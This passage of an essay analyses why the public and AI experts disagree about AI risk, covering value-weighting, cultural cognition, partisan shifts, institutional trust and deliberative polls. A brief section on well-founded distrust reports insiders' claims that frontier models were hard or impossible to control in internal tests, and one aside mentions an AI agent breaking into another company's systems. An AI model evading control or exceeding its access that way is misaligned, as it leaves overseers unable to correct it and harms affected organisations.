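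A lack of information probably explains some of the gap between public and expert views of AI's benefits too, such as the disagreement about whether AI makes people more productive. But the public does see some benefits. The CBS News poll of September 2026 found Americans optimistic about the scientific advances AI could bring and still worried about their jobs.

The deficit model is weakest at explaining views on human relationships. On the forecasting panel, the public and the experts were almost equally likely to expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships. Yet in Pew's survey, the public was much more worried than experts about AI weakening connections between people. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different samples and wording, but it suggests that people can agree about what AI will do and still disagree about how much it matters.

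## The view that the public judges risk by other values

Two people can agree about how many deaths a technology will cause and still disagree about how risky it is. One may count only the deaths, while the other may also consider whether the victims accepted the danger, who benefits, whether anyone could stop the harm once it began, and how many people could die at once. If experts judge AI in the first way and the public in the second, more information won't resolve the disagreement, because neither group is making a factual mistake.

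### Dread and the unknown

The classic evidence for this view comes from *Rating the Risks* (1979), for which the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked three groups of laypeople and 15 risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The third lay group, members of a club for business and professional people, ranked it eighth. The experts ranked it 20th, and were more worried than the laypeople about familiar things such as surgery, swimming and X-rays.

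The experts' scores followed each hazard's annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have equated risk with annual deaths. The laypeople's scores followed annual deaths only loosely, partly because the laypeople were thinking about disasters. Almost 40% of them expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, and had put the odds against it in any year at about two million to one.

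Another part of the disagreement isn't factual. All four groups rated the hazards on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, controllable, familiar and dreaded each one was. The experts' ratings were much like everyone else's, and nuclear power came out at or near the worst end of every scale. But the experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that an accident would be fatal, and the number of deaths people expected in normal and disastrous years.

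The experts agreed that people dread nuclear power and don't choose to be exposed to it, but they didn't count dread or lack of choice as part of the risk. This is the study's strongest evidence that values matter, but it could also mean that experts use the word "risk" more narrowly than the public does. If asked how acceptable each hazard was, the experts too might have given more weight to dread.

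Hazards that scored badly on one characteristic often scored badly on others. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many related ratings, and found two. Slovic later called them dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people feel they can't control it, it could kill many people at once, or those in danger get few of the benefits. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. An AI-controlled weapon would probably score high on dread risk. The schoolteacher's fear that children will stop thinking for themselves fits better under unknown risk, because the damage would be gradual and hard to see.

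### Two AI risks with the same expected deaths

Suppose a medical chatbot gives fatally bad advice to 100 users every year, and an AI system running a country's electricity grid has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that kills a million people. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so both systems have 100 expected deaths a year (1 × 100 for the chatbot and 0.0001 × 1,000,000 for the grid).

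Someone could accept all these numbers and still think the grid risk is worse. People choose to use the chatbot but can't easily opt out of the grid. Engineers can learn from the first few chatbot deaths and fix the problem, but the first grid failure would already be a catastrophe. A million deaths at once could also bring down hospitals and governments, which a hundred deaths a year for 10,000 years would not.

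Suppose someone thinks that *n* deaths in one year are as bad as *n*<sup>1.2</sup> separate deaths, because large disasters do extra damage. The chatbot then scores 100<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 251. The grid scores 0.0001 × 1,000,000<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 1,585, so the grid is roughly six times as bad on this measure.

The opposite ranking is also defensible. Over ten years the chatbot will kill about 1,000 people, while there is a 99.9% chance that the grid failure won't happen. A health minister who wants to save people who are definitely going to die would fix the chatbot first. Treating the two risks as equal is also a value judgment, since it assumes that a death counts the same however it happens.

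Real AI risks are harder to compare because nobody can count failures that haven't happened yet. The 1 in 10,000 would be an expert's judgment, and experts are often overconfident. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test in which seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. All seven ranges missed. If each range really had a 50% chance of being right and the engineers' errors were independent, the probability of that would be 1 in 128.

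Someone who knows this might think there is a 10% chance that the grid's true risk is 1 in 100. She should then expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 deaths a year from the grid and rate it far riskier than the chatbot, even if she cares only about expected deaths. Her survey answers would look the same as those of someone who dreads catastrophe.

Laypeople make mistakes about risk too. Slovic and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They also overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes. Some differences between laypeople and experts therefore come from misinformation rather than different values.

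### How Germans and AI academics weigh risk and benefit

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring these weights for AI. The study surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population and 119 academic AI experts, about two thirds of them from Germany. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and lists of recent authors and speakers, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Just under half of the 119 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, and most of the others said they were "well-informed".

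Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". For each statement, they said how likely it was to come true within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

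| | AI experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Average personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Average benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Average overall value | −4 | −20 |
| Weight given to risk | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight given to benefit | 0.623 | 0.703 |

The weights come from a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts each person's overall rating from their ratings of risk and benefit. If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the formula predicts that this person's overall rating will be 3.6 points lower. For two experts, the predicted difference is only 2 points. Benefit counts for more than risk in both groups, about twice as much among the public and three times as much among the experts. The difference between the public's and experts' risk weights is probably real, but the difference between their benefit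 weights could easily be due to chance.

The difference in weights explains almost none of the gap in overall ratings, though it looks like good evidence that the two groups have different values. Brauner and colleagues stress that experts discount risk more heavily, but if we put the public's average risk and benefit into the experts' formula, it predicts an overall rating of −20, the same as the public's actual rating. The experts' lighter weight on risk would raise the figure, but their formula also starts lower. An expert who rated risk and benefit at the middle of the scale would rate AI at −10 overall, compared with −4 for a member of the public. The public's overall rating is lower because people see more risk and less benefit in AI, not because they combine the two differently.

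Values could still affect how useful or risky people think AI is. For example, whether someone considers a robot companion useful depends on what they think friendship is for. Members of the public who rated AI as more useful also tended to rate it as less risky (a correlation of −0.64 between benefit and risk). The correlation was much weaker among experts (−0.30). Useful technologies aren't usually safer, so many people may have a general feeling about AI that influences both ratings.

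Some of the difference was clearly about facts. Compared with the experts, the public thought AI more likely to destroy humanity, make people lonely or escape human control within ten years. The experts thought AI more likely to improve health, but also to favour certain groups of people.

All these averages depend on which statements were chosen. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion paper on the public's answers, acknowledges that the selection may be biased and that many of the statements are broad. In addition, the public answered in German and the experts in English, and a phrase like "socially harmful" may be slightly stronger in one language than in the other.

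### How values can change what people believe

The explanations so far are that people agree on the facts but weigh them differently. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan has a different theory, called cultural cognition, in which people's values influence which facts they accept. On this view, someone who distrusts big business will be more convinced by evidence that an industrial product is dangerous than someone who admires big business.

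Kahan and his colleagues tested this on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, which most people knew little about. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* describes an experiment in which some of the 1,850 participants read balanced information about its risks and benefits and others read none. The information divided people, though it should have moved them in the same direction if ignorance were the problem. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), people with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that the benefits were greater, while people with egalitarian or communitarian values tended to conclude that the risks were.

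The experiment also suggests why people who know about a new technology often like it. People with pro-commerce values were more likely to have already heard of nanotechnology. Their enthusiasm may have led them to learn about it, rather than the other way round. The same could be true of people who choose a career in AI.

The meaning people attach to a fact also seems to affect whether they accept it. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes another experiment by Kahan and colleagues. They gave people the same scientific information about climate change but varied what it seemed to imply. When they mentioned geoengineering (large-scale technical intervention in the climate) as a supplement to cutting emissions, people with different values disagreed less about whether the science was valid. If people respond to AI warnings the same way, a warning about job losses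 may convince more of them when it comes with a solution they like.

There is some evidence that similar values affect views of AI. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate AI course. They used Kahan's measures of individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society) and egalitarianism, and also measured risk aversion and scepticism about technology. All four predicted the public's attitudes to AI. The students were about half a standard deviation less individualistic and less sceptical of technology than the public, and slightly less averse to risk. But the student sample was too small for the full analysis, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap in views these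 differences explain.

Internationally, broad values seem to be weak predictors of people's views on AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 country samples. They sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. Secular thinking went with more favourable views of AI in one group and possibly with less favourable views in another. The best predictor was optimism about science and technology in general, but this explains little because AI is itself a technology.

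### Why Democrats became more worried than Republicans

Cultural cognition seems to predict that Democrats will worry more about AI than Republicans, because they tend to be more egalitarian and more suspicious of big business, and a few rich companies control the technology. Democrats were more worried in 2026, but they had not been in earlier years.

| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
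|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |

These figures come from Pew surveys reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and, for 2026, by Roser. They group independents with the party they lean towards. Republicans were 13 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023 and 7 points less concerned in 2026. People's basic values rarely change that fast. If egalitarianism by itself made people fear AI, Democrats should have been more worried than Republicans throughout.

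One explanation is that voters are following their leaders. President Trump's second administration promoted AI and removed some earlier federal oversight. The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios Harris poll in which Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but very different ones two years later. The newspaper writes that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of these companies, which is hard to reconcile with the poll's finding that 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year, not much below the 44% of Republicans.

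The timing only partly fits this explanation. Fourteen points of the 20-point swing between the parties had occurred by June 2025, five months into Trump's term. But concern among Democrats had already risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, under a Democratic president. ChatGPT's release is a more likely cause of that rise than anything party leaders did.

Research on state politicians gives some support to the idea that AI began as a nonpartisan issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and a study of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support from both parties in the early years, partly because the parties hadn't yet settled on positions for others to follow. This helps explain how voters could have changed sides once leaders took positions, but it doesn't show that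 they changed for that reason.

People could also have kept their values and responded to a change in who holds power. A Democrat who has always worried about governments and companies abusing technology has more to worry about when she distrusts the president. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country, so their doubts seem to have been about the US government at the time rather than about regulation.

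The partisan shift in worry about AI since 2023 looks more like a reaction to leaders, or to who is in power, than a direct result of stable values. A defender of cultural cognition could plausibly reply that AI gained its political meaning only when technology companies became associated with Trump, but a theory that can explain Democrats being less worried and then more worried doesn't predict much.

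The parties are also still fairly close on AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports a survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. The parties differed by 65 points on AI regulation and by 75 on immigration. Both gaps are very large, but a question that names two politicians is likely to produce a large gap. On AI, 24% thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same, compared with 7% on immigration.

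Party affiliation can't explain much of the gap between the public and experts. Republicans were less worried than Democrats in 2026, but they were still more than three times as likely to be mostly concerned about AI as the experts Pew surveyed in 2024.

### Whether experts really judge risk differently

Some psychologists doubt that experts and laypeople judge risk differently at all. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies then available and found little evidence that experts' judgments were either different or more accurate. The early studies had weak methods, and later ones compared groups that also differed in social background. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, note that only one earlier study had tested which group judged the size of risks more accurately.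 It used a mixed group of 15 experts and convenience samples of laypeople.

The nuclear power result has a serious problem because it relies on a comparison with only 15 experts. A group that small can't show how experts in general think, especially when its members come from different fields.

The criticism also applies to some AI studies. In the German survey, 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the experts' median age was about 37, compared with 51 for the public. The regression didn't adjust for either difference. The criticism applies less to Pew's much larger comparison. The high share of men among Pew's experts explains little of the gap in optimism, though age, income and education might explain more.

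Experts also have values and interests. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts were especially tolerant of risks from technology in their own field. Career interest is one possible reason. Another is that people who think a technology is too dangerous don't go to work on it, just as people worried about AI are drawn to jobs in AI risk.

The hardest problem is separating a value from a belief. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues treat scepticism about technology as a cultural value, but they measured it partly by asking whether people agreed that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". Someone could agree because of their temperament or because they had read about an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. This question overlaps with questions about AI, so it is unsurprising that people who agree with the statement also have doubts about AI.

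In a better test, researchers would give experts and the public the same descriptions of the chatbot and the electricity grid, including the same probabilities and death tolls, and ask which one to make safer first. They would also need to ask whether participants believed the numbers, because someone who thought the grid was more dangerous than described would appear to have different values.

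## The view that the public distrusts those in charge

Someone who reads that a chatbot will kill 100 users a year has to decide whether to believe the company or agency that gave the figure. Many people may differ from experts in how much they trust that source. Even if they have no settled view of the technology, they may expect companies to cut corners on safety and governments to let them, and so count the people in charge among the risks. This would fit Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own, though those humans could just as well be terrorists as executives.

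### How trust can replace knowledge

Most people can't check whether a nuclear plant is safe, so they rely on whoever manages it. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested whether this reliance depends on how much people know. They asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities responsible. Trust correlated strongly with perceived risk and benefit for hazards people knew little about, but not significantly for hazards they knew well.

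Siegrist and Cvetkovich surveyed 91 students at one American university. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so trust may still have mattered a little for the familiar hazards.

Trust also seemed to explain part of the tendency to see useful things as safe, since the link between perceived risk and benefit weakened once Siegrist and Cvetkovich took trust into account. In the German survey of opinions on AI, that link was much stronger among the public than among experts. We would expect this if the public relied on trust, which affects both ratings, and experts relied on what they knew about each use of AI.

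### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

On this theory, people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. But they also use what they do know to decide whom to trust. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, who did this after the Chernobyl accident.

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the Cumbrian hills. Scientists and politicians dismissed the contamination as negligible. On 20 June the government banned farmers from moving or slaughtering sheep, and scientists assured them the ban would last about three weeks. The government then extended it indefinitely, and about 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne wrote.

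The scientists had based their prediction on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium keeps passing into the grass and from there into the lambs. The farmers had no way to spot this mistake, but they could tell when the advice about sheep was wrong. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass, but one farmer said the lambs would turn the valley into a desert within days. To test a mineral that might bind the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

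If experts are confident and wrong about things people can check, people have good reason to doubt them about things they can't. Scientists insisted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, not the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, because the mix of isotopes matched fresh fallout. Many farmers privately disagreed. When Wynne asked why, they talked about a 1957 fire at Sellafield and the secrecy that followed. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

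Wynne lists seven things by which laypeople judge experts. The table puts them as questions.

| Question | What the farmers saw |
|---|---|
| Do the experts' predictions come true? | A three-week ban became indefinite |
| Do their claims use what other people know? | They tested sheep without considering where each flock grazed |
| Do their experiments? | They fenced in hill sheep despite warnings |
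| Do they express their knowledge in a form people recognise? | They sounded certain to people used to uncertainty |
| Do they accept criticism? | They didn't admit serious mistakes |
| Who do they work for, and what is their record? | The authorities had been secretive about the 1957 fire |
| What related experience do people have? | Farmers had lived beside Sellafield for decades |

*Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical Times Higher Education review of a book that includes Wynne's study, is less flattering to the farmers. It concludes that local people had great difficulty understanding science and were generally suspicious of experts. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the farmers knew sheep well without knowing much about isotopes. Some of their suspicions also contradicted each other, since they accused the scientists both of knowing all along that the contamination would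 last and of being too ignorant to predict it. The experts were badly wrong in this case, so the case can't show how often distrust is a good guide.

Wynne also gives a reason to be careful with polls about trust. Many farmers had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, so they kept their doubts to themselves. He thinks a survey could easily have recorded these farmers as "don't know".

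### Experts are sceptical too

The American public and AI experts gave similar answers when Pew Research Center asked them in 2024 about the people and institutions in charge of AI.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
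| More worried about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that distrust explains the gap. Even if everyone who trusted the government to regulate AI were optimistic about AI, and nobody else were, the nine-point difference in distrust would produce only a nine-point gap in optimism. The actual gap was 39 points. Distrust of companies differed by only four points, so it would explain even less.

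Distrust could explain more of the gap between public and expert views if the same doubts affected the two groups differently. An expert who distrusts a company may be able to test its model herself, while most people have only the company's assurances. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's theory predicts that distrust will frighten people more when they know less. To test this, researchers would have to compare how strongly trust and worry are correlated among experts and among the public.

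Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies, although the two groups had similar confidence in the government. One university expert complained that members of Congress didn't seem to understand AI at all. An expert at a private company thought responsibility had too little influence on what companies build and how quickly they release it.

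Experts already had doubts about the government by 2021. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares machine learning researchers with the US public on a four-point trust scale from 0 to 3. On average, the researchers gave the US government 0.94 and the public gave it 1.05, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

More recent polls show that Americans still have little confidence in those in charge. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. In December, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that few expect those leaders to act in the public's best interests.

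Yet most people in the AP-NORC poll also wanted the government to keep AI under human control, though people can want the government to do something without expecting it to succeed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a science teacher from Utah who complained that the government was letting companies do "whatever they want". But a truck driver from Minnesota was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could have this worry even if he trusted every company and regulator involved, because the trucks would be working as their makers intended.

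### Trust and concern in different countries

If distrust makes people worry, people should worry less about AI in countries where more of them trust their government to regulate it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports surveys from 25 countries, which allow a rough check of this prediction.

| Country | Trust their own country to regulate AI | More concerned than excited about AI |
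|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 19% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 32% |
| Israel | 72% | 21% |
| Australia | About two thirds or more | 49% |
| United States | 44% | 50% |
| Greece | 22% | 47% |

Most of these countries fit the pattern, but Australians are nearly as worried as Americans and much more trusting. India may fit partly because only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, and people who have barely heard of a technology have little reason to worry about it.

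Trust and worry are also linked within countries. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same study, reports that in 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece the difference was 35 points.

A link among individuals can fail to explain a difference between countries, as it does for Britain and Japan. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) surveyed 1,040 British and 2,195 Japanese adults in November 2024. In both countries, people who trusted the government, university scientists and other people more also tended to trust AI more. Average trust in AI on a seven-point scale was 3.41 in Japan and 2.48 in Britain.

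Japanese respondents trusted their government more than British respondents did, but trusted scientists and other people less. If we multiply these differences by the effects that Pickering and colleagues estimated, we would expect the Japanese to trust AI slightly less than the British, but they trusted it almost a point more. Something other than trust in institutions must explain this, perhaps the greater optimism about AI that the survey found in Japan.

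### Does distrust cause the worry?

People may worry about a technology because they distrust the authorities, or they may distrust anyone who runs it because they already dislike it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared these possibilities using three sets of British data on genetically modified food. They concluded that trust in regulators mostly reflected how acceptable people found the food. People's general good or bad feeling about the food accounted for much of the connection between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptability.

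An effect of trust on perceived risk is hard to distinguish from the effect of a general attitude to AI on both. Suppose people's general attitude to AI correlates at 0.7 with trust in regulators and at −0.7 with perceived risk, and trust and perceived risk have no effect on each other. Trust and perceived risk would still correlate at 0.7 × −0.7 = −0.49, which would look like a strong effect of trust. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's results have the same ambiguity. If trust mostly reflects a general attitude, controlling for trust would weaken the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit even if trust caused neither.

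A recent study of AI has the same problem. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) surveyed 923 Swiss adults. People who trusted AI providers and regulators tended to trust AI itself more, and those who trusted AI were willing to give it a larger role in tasks such as medical diagnosis. Michel and Siegrist acknowledge that other causal models could fit the same correlations.

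Some surveys don't find the expected link. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey from June 2018 in which trust in those who develop or manage AI did not predict support for developing it. Few people knew much about AI then, so on Siegrist and Cvetkovich's theory trust should have mattered a great deal. Perhaps it didn't because people hadn't yet connected AI with particular companies or agencies. *Beyond Risk Reduction* found that people in China who were generally trusting saw more benefits in AI but also more risks.

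A better test would use a change in trust unrelated to AI, and the 2024 US election provided something close to one. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. Attitudes to AI can hardly have caused such large changes. Concern about AI moved as the distrust theory predicts, falling by ten points among Republicans and rising by ten points among Democrats between 2023 and 2026.

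This is some evidence that distrust causes worry, though voters may just have been following their party's leaders. But the effect looks too small to explain the gap in concern between the public and experts. The parties' difference in trust shifted by 54 points, and their difference in concern by 20. At that rate, the nine-point difference between the public's and experts' distrust of government would produce a gap in concern of about three points, but Pew found a gap of 36.

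The 25-country survey could provide another test. In most of those countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. If distrust causes worry, these supporters should also be less concerned about AI than other people in the same country.

### Do people care who is in charge?

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing who oversees AI and leaving everything else the same. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between two invented proposals for regulating AI at a time. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

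People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, but they chose government oversight only about three points more often than oversight by firms. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government oversight, Brazilians slightly preferred oversight by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

People who deeply distrust both governments and firms would have little reason to prefer either as an enforcer, so a weak preference between the two doesn't establish that people care far more about what the rules are for than about who enforces them. Many Americans may be in that position, given how similar their confidence in the two was in Pew's survey. A choice that included universities or independent scientific bodies would be a better test of whether the enforcer matters, since Americans in the 2018 survey trusted both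 more than the US government.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people's trust in government or technology firms didn't predict whether they supported regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust did predict support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it, with trust in government and trust in industry predicting it in opposite directions. The results may differ because the questions were about different policies. Most people support some regulation whomever they trust, but slowing or banning AI is more divisive.

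None of these experiments varied who builds an AI system. In interviews about AI for use in childbirth, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* found that patients trusted university researchers more than companies, which they thought were mainly after profit. Specialists may judge AI in a similar way. In *From resistance to reliance*, 16 of the 18 radiologists interviewed said that the institution behind an AI system affected their trust in it. But people don't always know what influences them, so a better test would describe the same system to everyone, tell half of them that a university built it and the other half that a company did, and ask how risky it is.

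### When distrust is well founded

The public's distrust may be justified, whether or not it causes their worries. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Axios they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

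These employees know things the public doesn't, and presumably benefit when their companies sell more AI, so their doubts deserve some weight. But the sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees "many" means. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter.

The report raises two reasons to distrust executives. They might be willing to release a dangerous model, or unable to tell whether a model is dangerous. The companies' replies mostly address the first. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so would hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Holding back a model is evidence of caution, but it doesn't show that anyone can control the model. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

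The employees' doubts aren't evidence that the public had good reasons for its own. Most Americans already lacked confidence in AI companies in August 2024, long before these models existed. Someone who distrusts every company will be right about any that fails, but can't use that distrust to predict which one will. Distrust is more useful when it depends on how companies and governments behave, such as whether their predictions come true and whether they admit mistakes.

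The farmers' distrust mostly met that standard, because it grew as the scientists' predictions failed. Americans' trust in federal information seems to depend more on which party is in power, though a Democrat could argue that the agencies have changed too.

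## What changes when citizens are briefed and deliberate

An ordinary survey can't easily separate people who fear AI because they know little about it from people who know enough and object anyway. One way to tell them apart is to give people evidence and time to discuss it, then ask what they think. Organisers have done this with more than 3,000 people in a dozen countries.

### What each explanation predicts

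The simplest prediction comes from the deficit model, which holds that people worry because they lack information. If that is right, those who learn more should move towards the experts' views, expecting more good from AI and worrying less about jobs and human connection, where Pew found the largest gaps in concern. They might also come to think a disaster is more likely, since experts do.

If public and expert views differ because of values, people should mostly keep the same views after deliberating. They may become surer of their opinions or better at explaining them, but learning facts about chatbots for a weekend shouldn't change what they think friendship is for.

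If public concern about AI comes from distrust, we would expect people to accept a use of AI when they can refuse it or someone they trust can check it, and to reject the same use without those protections.

The question-wording explanation predicts less change, because organisers ask the same questions before and after deliberation, and deliberation can't remove a bias in the wording. But if many people were guessing or had no opinion the first time, their answers should change a lot once they have thought about the question.

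These predictions overlap. A person may want a chatbot to ask for consent because she distrusts the company behind it, or because she thinks people should be asked. Most experts also told Pew they worried more about too little regulation than too much, so a citizen who comes to favour a regulator may be moving towards the experts' position.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

The most detailed results come from a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave, which Meta held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. They answered two surveys, and a control group of 1,108 answered the same surveys without deliberating (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

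Participants met by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and helped each group write questions for panels of experts with competing views. The briefing material gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. The table gives percentages of participants before and after the weekend.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
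| Think AI has a positive impact | 78 to 82 | 56 to 61 | 66 to 75 | 50 to 54 |
| Know what a chatbot "hallucination" is | 25 to 33 | 40 to 60 | 29 to 46 | 34 to 50 |
| Have used ChatGPT or similar | 62 to 74 | 62 to 69 | 64 to 74 | 60 to 71 |
| Would let chatbots use past conversations without telling users | 42 to 30 | 34 to 25 | 45 to 38 | 44 to 34 |
| Would let them do so if users know and can delete the history | 77 to 83 | 78 to 81 | 75 to 88 | 67 to 78 |

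The first row supports the deficit model, since people in all four countries became more positive about AI. But the shift was small. The 4.6-point rise in the United States would close only about an eighth of the 39-point gap Pew found between the public and experts, though the comparison is rough because Pew's question about AI's effect on the country was different.

The rise also doesn't match how much people learned. The share of correct answers to five factual questions rose by an average of about 11 points in Germany, 9 in Spain and the United States, and less than 4 in Brazil. Yet views became more positive by almost as much in Brazil as in Germany, and by about twice as much in Spain as in the United States, though people in those two countries had learned the same amount. Four countries are too few to prove anything, but something besides knowledge probably affected people's views.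 Many participants tried a chatbot for the first time, and people who enjoy a weekend about AI may feel warmer towards it.

The share of participants who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in both Spain and the United States. They seem to have become more like the experts in this way too, seeing more of the benefits without overlooking the faults.

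### What the control groups add

To find out how much of a change comes from deliberating, Chang and colleagues subtract the change in the control group. On the proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them, the American participants' average support fell by 0.97 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The American control group's average fell by 0.37 over the same period, even though they had heard no arguments. The effect of the forum was therefore about 0.60, and more than a third of the fall would probably have happened without it.

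Chang and colleagues report this comparison only for the proposals, so some of the rise in positive views of AI might have happened without the forum.

Deliberation made no detectable difference on most of the proposals. Chang and colleagues tested 36 of them in each country and found significant effects on 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. That is 30 of 144 tests, compared with about seven expected by chance. The lack of detectable change on the rest looks like the stability that the values explanation predicts, and Chang and colleagues stress that an opinion that survives opposing arguments is also a considered judgment.

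The stability could have simpler explanations, though. The groups were too small to reveal modest shifts, and with 38 proposals to cover in one weekend, even ten hours of discussion would leave only about 16 minutes for each.

The control groups were also imperfect comparisons. YouGov recruited everyone from its opt-in panels and assigned those who were interested to one of the two groups. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate turned up and finished, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey, so the participants were a more select group. In Germany, the two groups already differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the deliberation. Only half of the largest German effect, a rise of 1.0 in support for chatbots that rely on the user's national organisations for information, came from participants becoming more favourable. The other half came from an unexplained fall in support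 among the controls.

### Consent and its limits

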